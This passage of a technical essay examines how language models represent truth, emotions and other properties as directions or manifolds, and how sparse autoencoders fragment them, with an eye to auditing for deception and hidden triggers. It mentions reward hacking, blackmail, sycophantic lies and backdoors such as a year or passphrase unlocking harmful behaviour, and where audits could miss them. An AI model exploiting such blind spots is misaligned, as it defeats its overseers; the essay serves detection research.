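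Testing more varied statements reveals more truth directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions vary with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on everything.

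Their explanation is that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They searched for these directions by fitting the best one for all kinds of truth, removing it from the activations and fitting another. This produced five perpendicular directions, and later ones that worked only for a single kind of truth. The model may store the same information in several places, so this result doesn't make truth a five-dimensional variable. They also looked only for linear structure, so the method could not have revealed a curve.

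The interventions were on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had modest effects. Steering with the specialised directions multiplied the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 1.05 on average, and the general directions multiplied it by about 0.93. The general directions may therefore detect falsehoods well without being what the model uses to produce true answers. For an auditor, the failure on sycophantic lies matters more than the exact number of dimensions. A list with one entry for truth, fitted to factual statements, would miss these lies, which are a common kind of dishonesty, but adding another direction could fix the gap.

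### Refusal, emotions and character

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites a 2025 study showing that refusal spans a multi-dimensional cone, although common steering methods assume a single direction. The cone contains every combination of a few directions in positive amounts. It has no curve to trace, so an auditor could describe it by listing the directions at its edges.

Emotions are the best candidate for a continuous feature. Psychologists often describe them by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses the steering vectors for emotions such as joy and anger to find two directions, one that recovers valence with a correlation of 0.97 and one that recovers arousal with a correlation of 0.87. The emotions form a rough circle in the plane of these directions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large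 Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which steering along the valence and arousal axes changed refusal and sycophancy, and another in which emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

The evidence for the circle itself is weaker, because the directions came from a regression on the model's own ratings of each emotion's valence and arousal. If those ratings form a circle, projecting the activations onto directions that predict the ratings this well will also produce a circle, whatever shape the activations have in the full space. If valence and arousal vary independently across ordinary text, they are reducible under the test used for weekdays, and an audit could list them as two separate features.

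Work on character often assumes that each trait is a single direction. *Steering Geometry* (2026) represents each of 20 human values by the average change that steering makes to the activations, and studies how the 20 directions are arranged. An average change is always one vector, so this method cannot show that a single value takes up several dimensions. OpenAI's toxic persona latent is better evidence that one direction can be enough, because adding or subtracting it controlled misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's success with simple steering on a model's recognition of tests also supports this, although neither experiment measured how many dimensions the property has. By contrast, Bhalla and colleagues found manifolds in Llama for political bias and epistemic uncertainty, which are more relevant to an auditor than weekdays are.

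### How a manifold can appear where there is none

Templated prompts are one source of error. If every prompt has the form "The meeting is on Monday" and only the day changes, nearly all the variation in the activations comes from the day. The shape formed by the days will then dominate the plot, even if it is a minor part of the activations in ordinary text. Small details of wording can also change how many dimensions a property appears to have. Vicidomini read each activation at a full stop after the answer, so the last token was the same in true and false sentences. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average advantage of a full probe over a single direction fell from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models. Truth looked one-dimensional in that case because the probe was partly detecting particular words.

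A second error comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which most of these plots use to find the directions along which a set of points varies most. A model could have four ordinary on-or-off features and no curve. Suppose a mildly harmful request activates features 1 and 2, a moderately harmful one activates 2 and 3, and a severely harmful one activates 3 and 4. If the four directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the three activations lie exactly on a semicircle of radius 1. A plot would show a smooth arc from mild to severe, even though four entries in a list of features would describe everything the model does.

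The mathematics that Karkada and colleagues used applies whenever similarity depends only on how far apart two values are and fades with distance. The principal components are then close to waves. For an ordered scale with two ends, the first component rises from one end to the other, and the second rises and falls, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. An arch means that the values don't lie along a single straight line, but they could form one curved feature or a row of overlapping ordinary ones. Two-dimensional plots can also hide structure. Modell and colleagues showed that the circles formed by days and months in such plots also move up and down in a third dimension.

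Researchers can also mistake the dimension of the data for the dimension of the property. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of activations for correct and incorrect answers separately from the task of distinguishing the two kinds of answer. A single direction may separate right from wrong even if the activations fill many dimensions. Vicidomini made a related mistake and retracted it. He had interpreted falsehood as a rotation of the activation, but artificial data in which falsehood only reversed the sign along one axis produced the same apparent rotation.

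### An experiment on deception

To find out whether deception is a direction, a set of directions or a curve, researchers would need lies that vary in size. A model could play a seller who gains by understating a car's mileage, an employee who reports sales, or a student who reports a test score. Researchers would first ask for the true figure, with no incentive to lie, to get the model's honest answer, much as Ying and colleagues recorded the model's own answers before adding a user's opinion. They could then measure each lie as the difference between the two figures and use the model's own replies as examples. The prompts should vary in wording and length so that a shared template doesn't affect the results.

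The researchers would fit three descriptions to activations from the same examples: one direction, several independent directions, and a curve. They would then test how well each predicts the size of lies in a situation not used in the fitting. If the curve predicts best, they would next move an activation along it from the position for a 10% lie to halfway towards the position for a 30% lie. The model should then understate the mileage by about 20%, but still give the true figure when asked for an honest answer. Moving the activation by the same amount in a random subspace should not produce this understatement. Inserting the seller's position on the curve into the employee's activation would test whether the two situations share a feature, as Feucht and colleagues did with months and addition.

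The researchers need another control, in which they ask the model to take 20% off a figure openly and honestly. The model might store "I am deceiving this person" along a single direction and the size of the lie on the curve it uses for any number. If the same curve appears in the control, it is part of how the model does arithmetic, and the feature an auditor needs to list for deception is still a single direction.

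## What sparse autoencoders do to a manifold

If models store some safety-relevant properties as curves, an auditor who works from a dictionary needs to know what an SAE does to a curve. Bhalla and colleagues studied this with a theorem, an experiment on artificial data and an experiment on Llama 3.1-8B. The SAEs they trained on Llama preserved the shape of each manifold but spread it over many overlapping latents, so no single latent or small group contained the whole curve.

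### Three ways to cover a curve

In the simplest arrangement, called subspace capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the flat subspace that contains the manifold. The same latents represent every point on the manifold, and their strengths work like coordinates. A helix has an embedding dimension of 3, so in principle three latents could capture it.

The alternative is tiling, in which each latent is active on only part of the manifold. It has two forms. In shattering, the parts hardly overlap, so one latent becomes inactive as the next becomes active. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the curve. Many of these latents do nearly the same job, and their total number is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

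Bhalla and colleagues compare shattering to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each respond when an animal is in a particular spot. An auditor could make some sense of a shattered manifold, because each latent has a clear local meaning and the latents are noticeably rarely active together. Dilution provides neither clue, and they regard it as the real problem for interpretability.

### What the recovery theorem guarantees

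Their theorem gives conditions under which capture must occur. Let *k* be the manifold's embedding dimension, and let the coherence μ be the largest dot product, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. Some group *S* of *k* latents must span the manifold's subspace, and the coherence must satisfy

μ < 1/(2*k* − 1)

If the SAE also reconstructs every point **x** on the manifold with an error of at most ε, then the group does nearly as well on its own:

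‖**x** − Σ *z*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖ ≤ *C*ε, summed over the latents *i* in *S*

Here *z*ᵢ is the strength of latent *i* and **d**ᵢ is its direction. In the theorem, **x** is measured from the manifold's centre, and *C* depends on *k* and μ but not on ε.

This holds because the latents in *S* can build every point exactly. If all the directions in the dictionary are nearly perpendicular, any other sparse combination that lands close to the same point must use almost the same latents at almost the same strengths. The guarantee weakens as the coherence μ approaches its limit, because the bound on the weight outside *S* contains the factor 1/(1 − (2*k* − 1)μ). For a circle, this factor is 1.4 when μ is 0.1 and 10 when μ is 0.3.

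The coherence condition is strict because it covers every pair of latents in the dictionary. For a circle the limit is one third, so no two directions may be less than about 70 degrees apart. Random directions in a large model would easily meet this limit. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the highest coherence between any two is typically about 0.09, low enough for manifolds with up to five embedding dimensions. But latents that tile a circle at intervals of 30 degrees have a coherence of 0.87. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries whose latents don't tile the manifold, and it doesn't show that training will produce such a dictionary.

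It also assumes an idealised procedure for computing the strengths, called orthogonal matching pursuit. This picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what remains, refitting all the chosen strengths at each step. A trained encoder instead computes every strength in a single pass. Suppose two latents have a coherence of 0.3 and an activation consists of the first latent at strength 1. Matching pursuit picks the first latent and stops, because nothing remains after the subtraction. An encoder that simply took dot products would also give the second latent a strength of 0.3. A threshold high enough to remove this false reading would also remove genuine readings of 0.3.

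*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading precision for speed. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. Because of this gap, an SAE could learn a dictionary that meets the theorem's conditions and still activate latents outside the group.

The theorem also allows negative strengths, while the latents in most SAEs can only add their directions. Two perpendicular latents of this kind reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart reach all of it, but each pair has a coherence of 0.5, which is over the limit. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that an ordinary SAE will capture such a circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team at Goodfire, makes the related point that strengths which can't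 be negative restrict a group of latents to a cone within its subspace.

### A test with known shapes

To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, for a total of 48 manifolds, and oriented each one randomly in a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the shapes to the same average size because large shapes would otherwise have dominated training. Each activation was a sum of points from a few of these manifolds, with almost no noise.

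They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, using sparsity budgets from 3 to 25. To score an SAE on one manifold, they switched off all latents except those whose directions best explained that manifold's contribution, then measured how much of the contribution remained. An SAE had captured a circle if two latents preserved nearly all of the circle's variance.

The SAEs showed shattering at low budgets and dilution at high ones, with capture working best in between. The latents formed the clearest groups, matching the known manifolds, at budgets of about 8 to 16. That range makes sense because each test activation contained four manifolds and the 48 manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so capturing all four would usually take ten or more latents. Dalili and Mahdavi's experiment is consistent with the low-budget result, since their SAEs used hundreds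 of latents for one feature when the budget was too small.

Lack of space probably did not cause the shattering and dilution. The embedding dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to at most 126, so the manifolds could have fit into 128 dimensions without superposition, although their random orientations made them overlap. The dictionary also had about four latents per dimension. Real models are thought to pack far more features into their available dimensions, so the artificial test is an easy case in this respect.

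Fel and colleagues found a similar failure in a second artificial test. The best-matching entry in a standard SAE accounted for about 53% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with 93% to 97% for dictionaries whose entries are small subspaces. The comparison favours the subspace dictionaries because the score counts only one entry per shape, and each entry in a standard SAE has only one dimension.

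### The same test on Llama

For the experiment on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of varied text. They compared five designs:

- Standard SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' strengths.
- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply that limit on average over a batch of activations.
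- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold that each latent must pass.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the designs that limit how many can be active set the limit at 64, 128 or 256. Of the 25 SAEs the paper lists, 15 met the requirement to explain more than 85% of the variance.

Nobody knows the true contribution of each manifold in Llama, so the team used activations from templated prompts, such as 150 that each gave a temperature and 199 that each gave a year, and repeated the scoring from the artificial test. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as latents were added, and levelled off only after their number was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. Each additional latent filled in a local stretch of the curve, much as short straight lines can approximate an arc.

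This is good evidence that the SAEs did not capture the manifolds compactly, but it's less clear how badly they failed. The result depends on how many dimensions a manifold really occupies. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that the circle of months has ripples in further dimensions, so an SAE that used more than two latents might be representing real structure. The published curve also averages over manifolds and designs, which could hide an SAE that did well on one shape. And since the artificial test showed that the budget matters, a budget outside the tested range of 64 to 256 might have worked better.

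The designs also divided manifolds differently. When Bhalla and colleagues mapped the space around the days of the week, latents were selective for individual days, but TopK SAEs separated the days by angle and standard SAEs used flat boundaries. This fits an earlier paper, *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which showed that each SAE design has built-in assumptions about how models encode concepts, and that these shape what it can detect. Two auditors using different designs could therefore get different entries for the same circle.

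Bhalla and colleagues also found that the directions in different SAEs' dictionaries matched poorly, but that the latents' activity matched closely across SAEs when they compared only the points on one manifold. They conclude that different SAEs preserve the same geometry even though their individual latents differ. That conclusion is plausible, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Almost nothing except the temperature changes along a curve of temperatures, so any two SAEs that reconstruct the curve well should have activity that varies in related ways.

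### Other evidence since April 2026

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the Llama experiment. Work on character counting gives some outside support for tiling: Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, and later T-Tech, found latents that each covered a range of positions. More recent papers complicate the explanation of why SAEs fragment concepts.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present the strongest challenge in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, where they argue that models do have basic features with fixed directions and that larger SAEs recover more of them. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. If SAEs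 cut up continuous shapes arbitrarily, we would expect less agreement.

However, latents can be stable and still tile a manifold. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows angles of up to 45.6 degrees. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close, but latents for neighbouring stretches of one curve could be. Their proof that SAEs recover the basic features also assumes that active features occur together in every combination of strengths. The two coordinates of a circle violate this assumption, because each one restricts the other. Their results are therefore good evidence that many latents are stable, but weaker evidence about whether those latents are parts of larger shapes.

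Peng and colleagues found that a latent for words beginning with "a" split into narrower ones as SAEs grew, then reappeared in the largest. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same sparsity budget as the largest, the latent no longer split. So a poorly chosen sparsity budget can fragment a feature even if the feature is an ordinary direction.

The training objective can also scatter a concept over several latents. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs on image models in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, which shares an author with Bhalla and colleagues' work. A latent for an object often failed to activate in the middle of the object, where other latents activated instead. They point out that the usual loss treats each patch of an image separately, so it doesn't reward an SAE for using the same latent on neighbouring patches. Adding such a reward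 improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings, although the SAEs reconstructed fine detail less well. An auditor who finds a concept scattered over several latents therefore can't assume that the model stores it as a manifold.

### What one latent tells an auditor

Llama's representation of years is an example of how an auditor could misread a diluted manifold. Bhalla and colleagues describe this representation as a helix. In most of their SAEs, some latents tracked a year's final digit, activating once every ten years, and others tracked the decade.

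A simplified version has one latent for each final digit and one for each decade. The year 1987 activates the latents for "7" and "the 1980s", so 30 latents are enough to identify every year in two centuries. An auditor who looked up the "7" latent would see 1917, 1947 and 1987, and would reasonably label it "numbers ending in 7". The "1980s" latent would look like a latent for a period of history. Both labels would be correct, but the auditor would have no reason to infer from them that the model places years in order along a curve.

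An auditor who reads the two labels together could even put the years in the wrong order. In this version, 1989 shares the latent for "9" with 1979 but shares no latents with 1990, so it looks closer to 1979 if the auditor goes by shared latents. The latents' directions can still put 1989 next to 1990, so the dictionary can preserve the order even though the auditor can't see it in the labels. Real latents overlap more smoothly, which would weaken the effect.

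This could matter if a model behaved well until a certain year and badly afterwards. A later layer could read the year from its position on the helix and respond to every year past a certain point. An auditor searching the labels for one such as "dates after 2026" might find nothing, even if every latent had a label.

Switching latents off one at a time might not help either. Under dilution, several latents cover each stretch of a manifold, so switching one off may barely change the model's behaviour. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the latent and the concept behind it don't matter.

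### Putting the pieces back together

If the geometry survives in the dictionary, an auditor might recover it by finding which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tried to do this from the latents' activity alone, without telling the method which manifolds to expect. They recorded only whether each latent was active, writing *s*ᵢ = 1 if latent *i* was active and *s*ᵢ = −1 if it was not. They then fitted an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, to the patterns of activity:

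*p*(**s**) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents. *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* is active overall, and the coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents *i* and *j* affect each other's chances of being active after the model accounts for all the others. If *J*ᵢⱼ is 0.5, the odds that latent *i* is active are about 7.4 times as high when latent *j* is active as when it isn't, and if *J*ᵢⱼ is −0.5, they are about 7.4 times lower.

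Accounting for the other latents helps remove indirect links. For example, latents for temperature and wind speed may often be active together because both appear in weather reports. If another latent detects weather reports, it can explain most of that link, and the direct coupling between the two may be close to zero.

The three arrangements should leave different patterns of couplings:

| Arrangement | Latents in the group | Couplings within the group |
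|---|---|---|
| Subspace capture | About as many as the embedding dimension | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Mixed |

The method therefore ignores the signs of the couplings and uses a standard algorithm to look for communities, which are groups of latents with strong positive or negative couplings. It then checks whether each group's activity varies mainly along a few dimensions, as it should if the group represents a manifold.

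Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity, but on only three manifolds: colours, days and temperature. They used the known labels to choose the three best latents for each manifold, which gave nine latents and 36 pairs, only nine of which were within a single manifold. Ising couplings separated the groups clearly, but so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer the Ising model, and it is too small to show how well either measure would work on a whole dictionary.

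They then applied the method to one BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine properties they had studied with labelled data. It also found the manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had looked for. An auditor reading these latents one at a time might have taken them for various kinds of technical language.

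A different kind of regrouping has had some success in self-driving. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) grouped latents by the correlation between their on-or-off activity, without using labels. The four resulting groups separated left turns, right turns, driving straight at low speed and driving straight at high speed. But the grouping still split speed, a continuous variable, into two entries.

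Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes their patterns of activity harder to separate. A latent for the final digit "7" might help represent years, prices and page numbers, but the algorithm assigns each latent to only one group. Couplings also form the least distinct groups under dilution, the arrangement the researchers found in Llama. Goodfire doubts that regrouping is the most efficient approach and is developing new dictionary designs instead.

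Regrouping is still worth trying in a targeted audit, because a group that makes sense can suggest a variable to test by steering. A complete audit would also have to draw conclusions from the absence of a group. For now, finding no group for a property is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it as a manifold, since a manifold's latents may be too diluted for the method to connect.

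## Whether manifolds make dictionaries miss rare features

A latent that covers part of a common manifold can't also represent a rare feature. If a growing dictionary covers weekdays and colours in ever finer detail, it might never include a latent for, say, a passphrase that unlocks harmful behaviour. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen by adapting Ari Brill's model of how neural networks divide their capacity among different parts of their data. They could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way. Dictionaries do miss rare features, but rarity alone could explain most of the known cases.

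### Dividing a fixed number of latents

Suppose that feature *i* is active on a fraction *p*ᵢ of activations and that the SAE has *n*ᵢ latents for it. Let *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) be the average loss, including the sparsity penalty, when only that feature is active. If each latent serves one feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the losses add up. Training then amounts to choosing the numbers *n*ᵢ that minimise

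Σ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), subject to Σ *n*ᵢ = *N*

where *N* is the size of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features and latents violate both assumptions. Danger does not appear anywhere in the sum, so a dangerous feature counts only for how often it is active and how much loss it causes.

If features are on-or-off, each has a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one, and a second latent doesn't reduce it further. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for each of the *N* most frequent features, and a dictionary ten times wider finds ten times as many.

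Manifolds can make a dictionary miss rare features because extra latents may keep lowering the loss on a manifold. Suppose a manifold is active on one token in 100, and one more latent would lower the loss by 0.001 each time. That saves 0.00001 per token. If a latent for a rare feature lowers the loss by at most 1 each time, and the feature is active on one token in a million, it saves at most 0.000001 per token. The manifold therefore gets the latent, even if it already has hundreds.

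### When wider dictionaries stop finding much

To solve the problem in general, Michaud and colleagues assume that the *i*th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β, where *n* is the number of latents assigned to it. A large α means that frequency drops steeply with rank, and a small β means that the loss falls slowly as latents are added.

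In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total loss. One more latent must therefore save the same amount on every feature, so *p*ᵢ*n*ᵢ^−(1+β) is the same for all of them. This gives

*n*ᵢ = κ*i*^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

for some constant κ. If the rarest feature found has rank *D* and gets about one latent, then κ = *D*^γ, and adding up all the latents gives

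*N* = *D*^γ (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + *D*^−γ)

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows roughly as *D*^(1−γ). *N* is then proportional to *D*, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number. *N* then grows as *D*^γ, so *D* grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, this exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times wider finds about five times as many features (10^0.7). The most frequent feature alone takes up about a third of the latents, however large the dictionary is.

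Coverage can be poor even when the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If α is close to zero and β is 0.05, that number eventually settles at about 5% of the number of latents.

A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off. When β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Measured relative to the top feature's frequency, a latent for the feature of rank *D* saves *D*^−1.5, and one more latent on the manifold saves β*n*^−(1+β). Setting the two equal, with β = 0.05, gives the following split:

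| Size of dictionary | Features found | Latents on the one manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 108,000 | about 892,000 |
| 10 million | about 560,000 | about 9.4 million |
| 100 million | about 2.9 million | about 97 million |

The 97 million latents reduce the manifold's loss to 40% of what it would be with one latent. Both figures depend on the loss following the same power law far beyond the roughly 10,000 latents that Michaud and colleagues tested on a single shape.

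On the test spheres, with a radius of 1 and a penalty of λ = 0.1, the loss can't keep falling indefinitely as latents are added. Reconstructing a point requires at least one active latent, so the loss never falls below 0.0975. In six dimensions, 12 latents already bring the average loss down to about 0.19, so adding more can only roughly halve it.

### What α and β might be

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents in two of these SAEs by how often they were active, and estimated from the slopes of the resulting curves that α might be about 0.5 to 0.7. They also made a "highly speculative" estimate from how quickly language models improve with size, assuming that these improvements come from learning rarer features. Another possibility is that feature frequencies follow Zipf's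 law, a common pattern in language in which the item of rank *i* has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*.

| Basis for the estimate | α | Increase in features found with a dictionary ten times wider, if β is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5.0 to 4.1 times |
| Growth of language models | 0.07 or 0.34 | 9.6 or 6.1 times |
| Zipf's law | 0 | approaching 10 times |

The first row seems to rest on a mistake. The measured slopes were −0.74 and −0.57, but a frequency that falls as *i*^−(1+α) has a slope of −(1+α), so α would be −0.26 or −0.43. Taken literally, those values would mean that the number of features discovered keeps pace with dictionary size. But latent frequencies don't reliably indicate feature frequencies. If 1,000 latents tile a manifold that is active on one token in 100, each may be active on only one in 100,000. Tiling would therefore make the slope shallower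 and hide a steep fall in the frequencies of the underlying features.

The β estimate of about 0.05 comes from hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. But when the points varied in length, a plateau appeared at about 2*d* latents, which Michaud and colleagues call probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice. They found the same plateau with JumpReLU SAEs, which use a different penalty. If it holds in real models, 1,000 manifolds with six embedding dimensions each would take up about 12,000 latents, a tiny share of a dictionary with millions.

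There is also a theoretical reason to expect lengths to vary. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argues that if a multi-dimensional feature is linear in the mathematical sense, each point on it must extend into a ray, with distance along the ray representing intensity. The whole manifold then shrinks towards the origin as the feature gets fainter.

The plateau still leaves some doubt. Michaud and colleagues don't know how SAEs would treat a curve that ripples through many dimensions, as some curves in language models seem to. And the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama did tile their manifolds. But even if each six-dimensional manifold took up 60 latents, ten times its embedding dimension, a dictionary of 34 million latents would have room for more than half a million manifolds. Tiling on that scale makes a dictionary harder to read but doesn't leave it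 short of latents.

### Looking for crowded latents

If thousands of latents tile one manifold, many of them should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's in Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high.

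In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE and found that each one's nearest neighbour was dead, meaning that it was never active over more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs weren't dividing up a manifold. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters, and they wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there during training before one latent in each pair died. An SAE trained on a vision model had many more close neighbours, but those could be duplicates.

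This check is better at detecting dense tiling on a curve than on a feature with many dimensions. With about 26 latents spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours already have a similarity of 0.97. On a six-dimensional sphere, neighbours among 10,000 evenly spread latents would be about 22 degrees apart, with a similarity of only about 0.93. The check is therefore good evidence that no single curve takes up most of the latents in these dictionaries, but it could miss thousands of latents on a feature with more dimensions.

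The character-counting study at Anthropic provides more direct evidence. If common manifolds took up a fixed share of the latents, larger dictionaries should have divided the character-count curve much more finely, but latents in the larger dictionaries covered similar ranges of counts. This result comes from only one curve, which has one intrinsic dimension, so features with many dimensions could behave differently.

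### A later measurement across layers

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured how fast reconstruction improves with dictionary size, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They fitted a power law at each layer and compared its exponent with estimates of the activations' intrinsic dimension and curvature. In the larger model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. Geometry also predicted the exponents better than depth alone did for blocks of layers left out of the fit.

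In the allocation model, the total loss falls as *N*^−α when discovery keeps pace and as *N*^−β when it doesn't. We would expect the exponent to depend on geometry in the second case, because β describes the shapes of features and α only their frequencies. Zaher and colleagues' result is therefore mildly worrying. But feature frequencies could also change from layer to layer along with the geometry, and these estimates describe whole activations, which mix many features. Zaher and colleagues also measured only reconstruction error, not the number of features each SAE found.

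They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds with dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 latents. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. The plateau at 2*d* latents may therefore be less reliable for manifolds that bend through more dimensions than the SAE's active latents can cover.

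### How rare a concept can be

The best evidence on what real dictionaries miss is still an early study of Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). It trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The model could name every London borough, but the study found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model a prompt about each concept, took the five most active latents and had the model write explanations of them. A human rater judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Concepts common in the training data usually had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't.

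A concept had a 50% chance of being included in a dictionary when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones, so its threshold was a little under one in 12 million. (If Amodei's figure of over 30 million features refers to this dictionary, it includes the dead latents.) By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

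This doesn't settle whether discovery keeps pace with size. In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as *N*^−(1+α) when discovery keeps pace and as *N*^−(1+β) when it doesn't. The number of live latents rose about 12-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, and the threshold fell by about the same factor. If discovery keeps pace, Zipf's law (α = 0) predicts a 12-fold fall. If manifolds took up most of the latents and β were 0.05, the fall would be 14-fold, which is too close to 12-fold to tell the two cases apart. The results do count against the combination of α = 0.5 and discovery that keeps pace, which predicts a 42-fold fall.

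Zipf's law is the simpler explanation, and Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest it. A dictionary with one latent for each of the most common concepts would produce much the same threshold even without manifolds.

A dictionary can represent something without having a dedicated latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. An auditor who searched the latents' labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

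### What rarity does by itself

Olah discussed the problem in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", another note in the same collection of Anthropic updates. A dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times more features. That would be at least 1.3 billion features, close to Amodei's later figure of a billion concepts. The argument assumes that each fact has its own feature, as Smith's essay objected. Olah thought it might be "effectively impossible" to find features below some frequency without a much more efficient method, and he explained the missing features by their rarity alone.

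A dictionary can miss a rare feature because the feature never appears in its training data. If a feature is active with probability *p*, the chance that it never appears in *U* independent activations is (1 − *p*)^*U*. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, point out that training repeatedly on the same activations cannot introduce a feature absent from them. They found that an SAE with about 32,000 latents reconstructed activations almost as well when it reused a sample of 40 million as when it saw 1.28 billion different ones. A feature active once in 100 million tokens has about a 67% chance of being absent from the smaller sample, but would almost certainly appear in the larger one.

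That saving is harmless for a small dictionary, which wouldn't include such a rare feature anyway. But Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of different activations needed grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size, with each latent requiring from about 1,200 to 2,400. If that continued, a dictionary with a billion latents would need more than a trillion different activations.

Even when a rare feature appears in the data, an SAE learns it slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active, so for the same error, a feature that is a thousand times rarer gets an average update a thousand times smaller. The paper proposes a training method that cancels this factor, which could help SAEs miss fewer rare features without changing how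 they handle manifolds.

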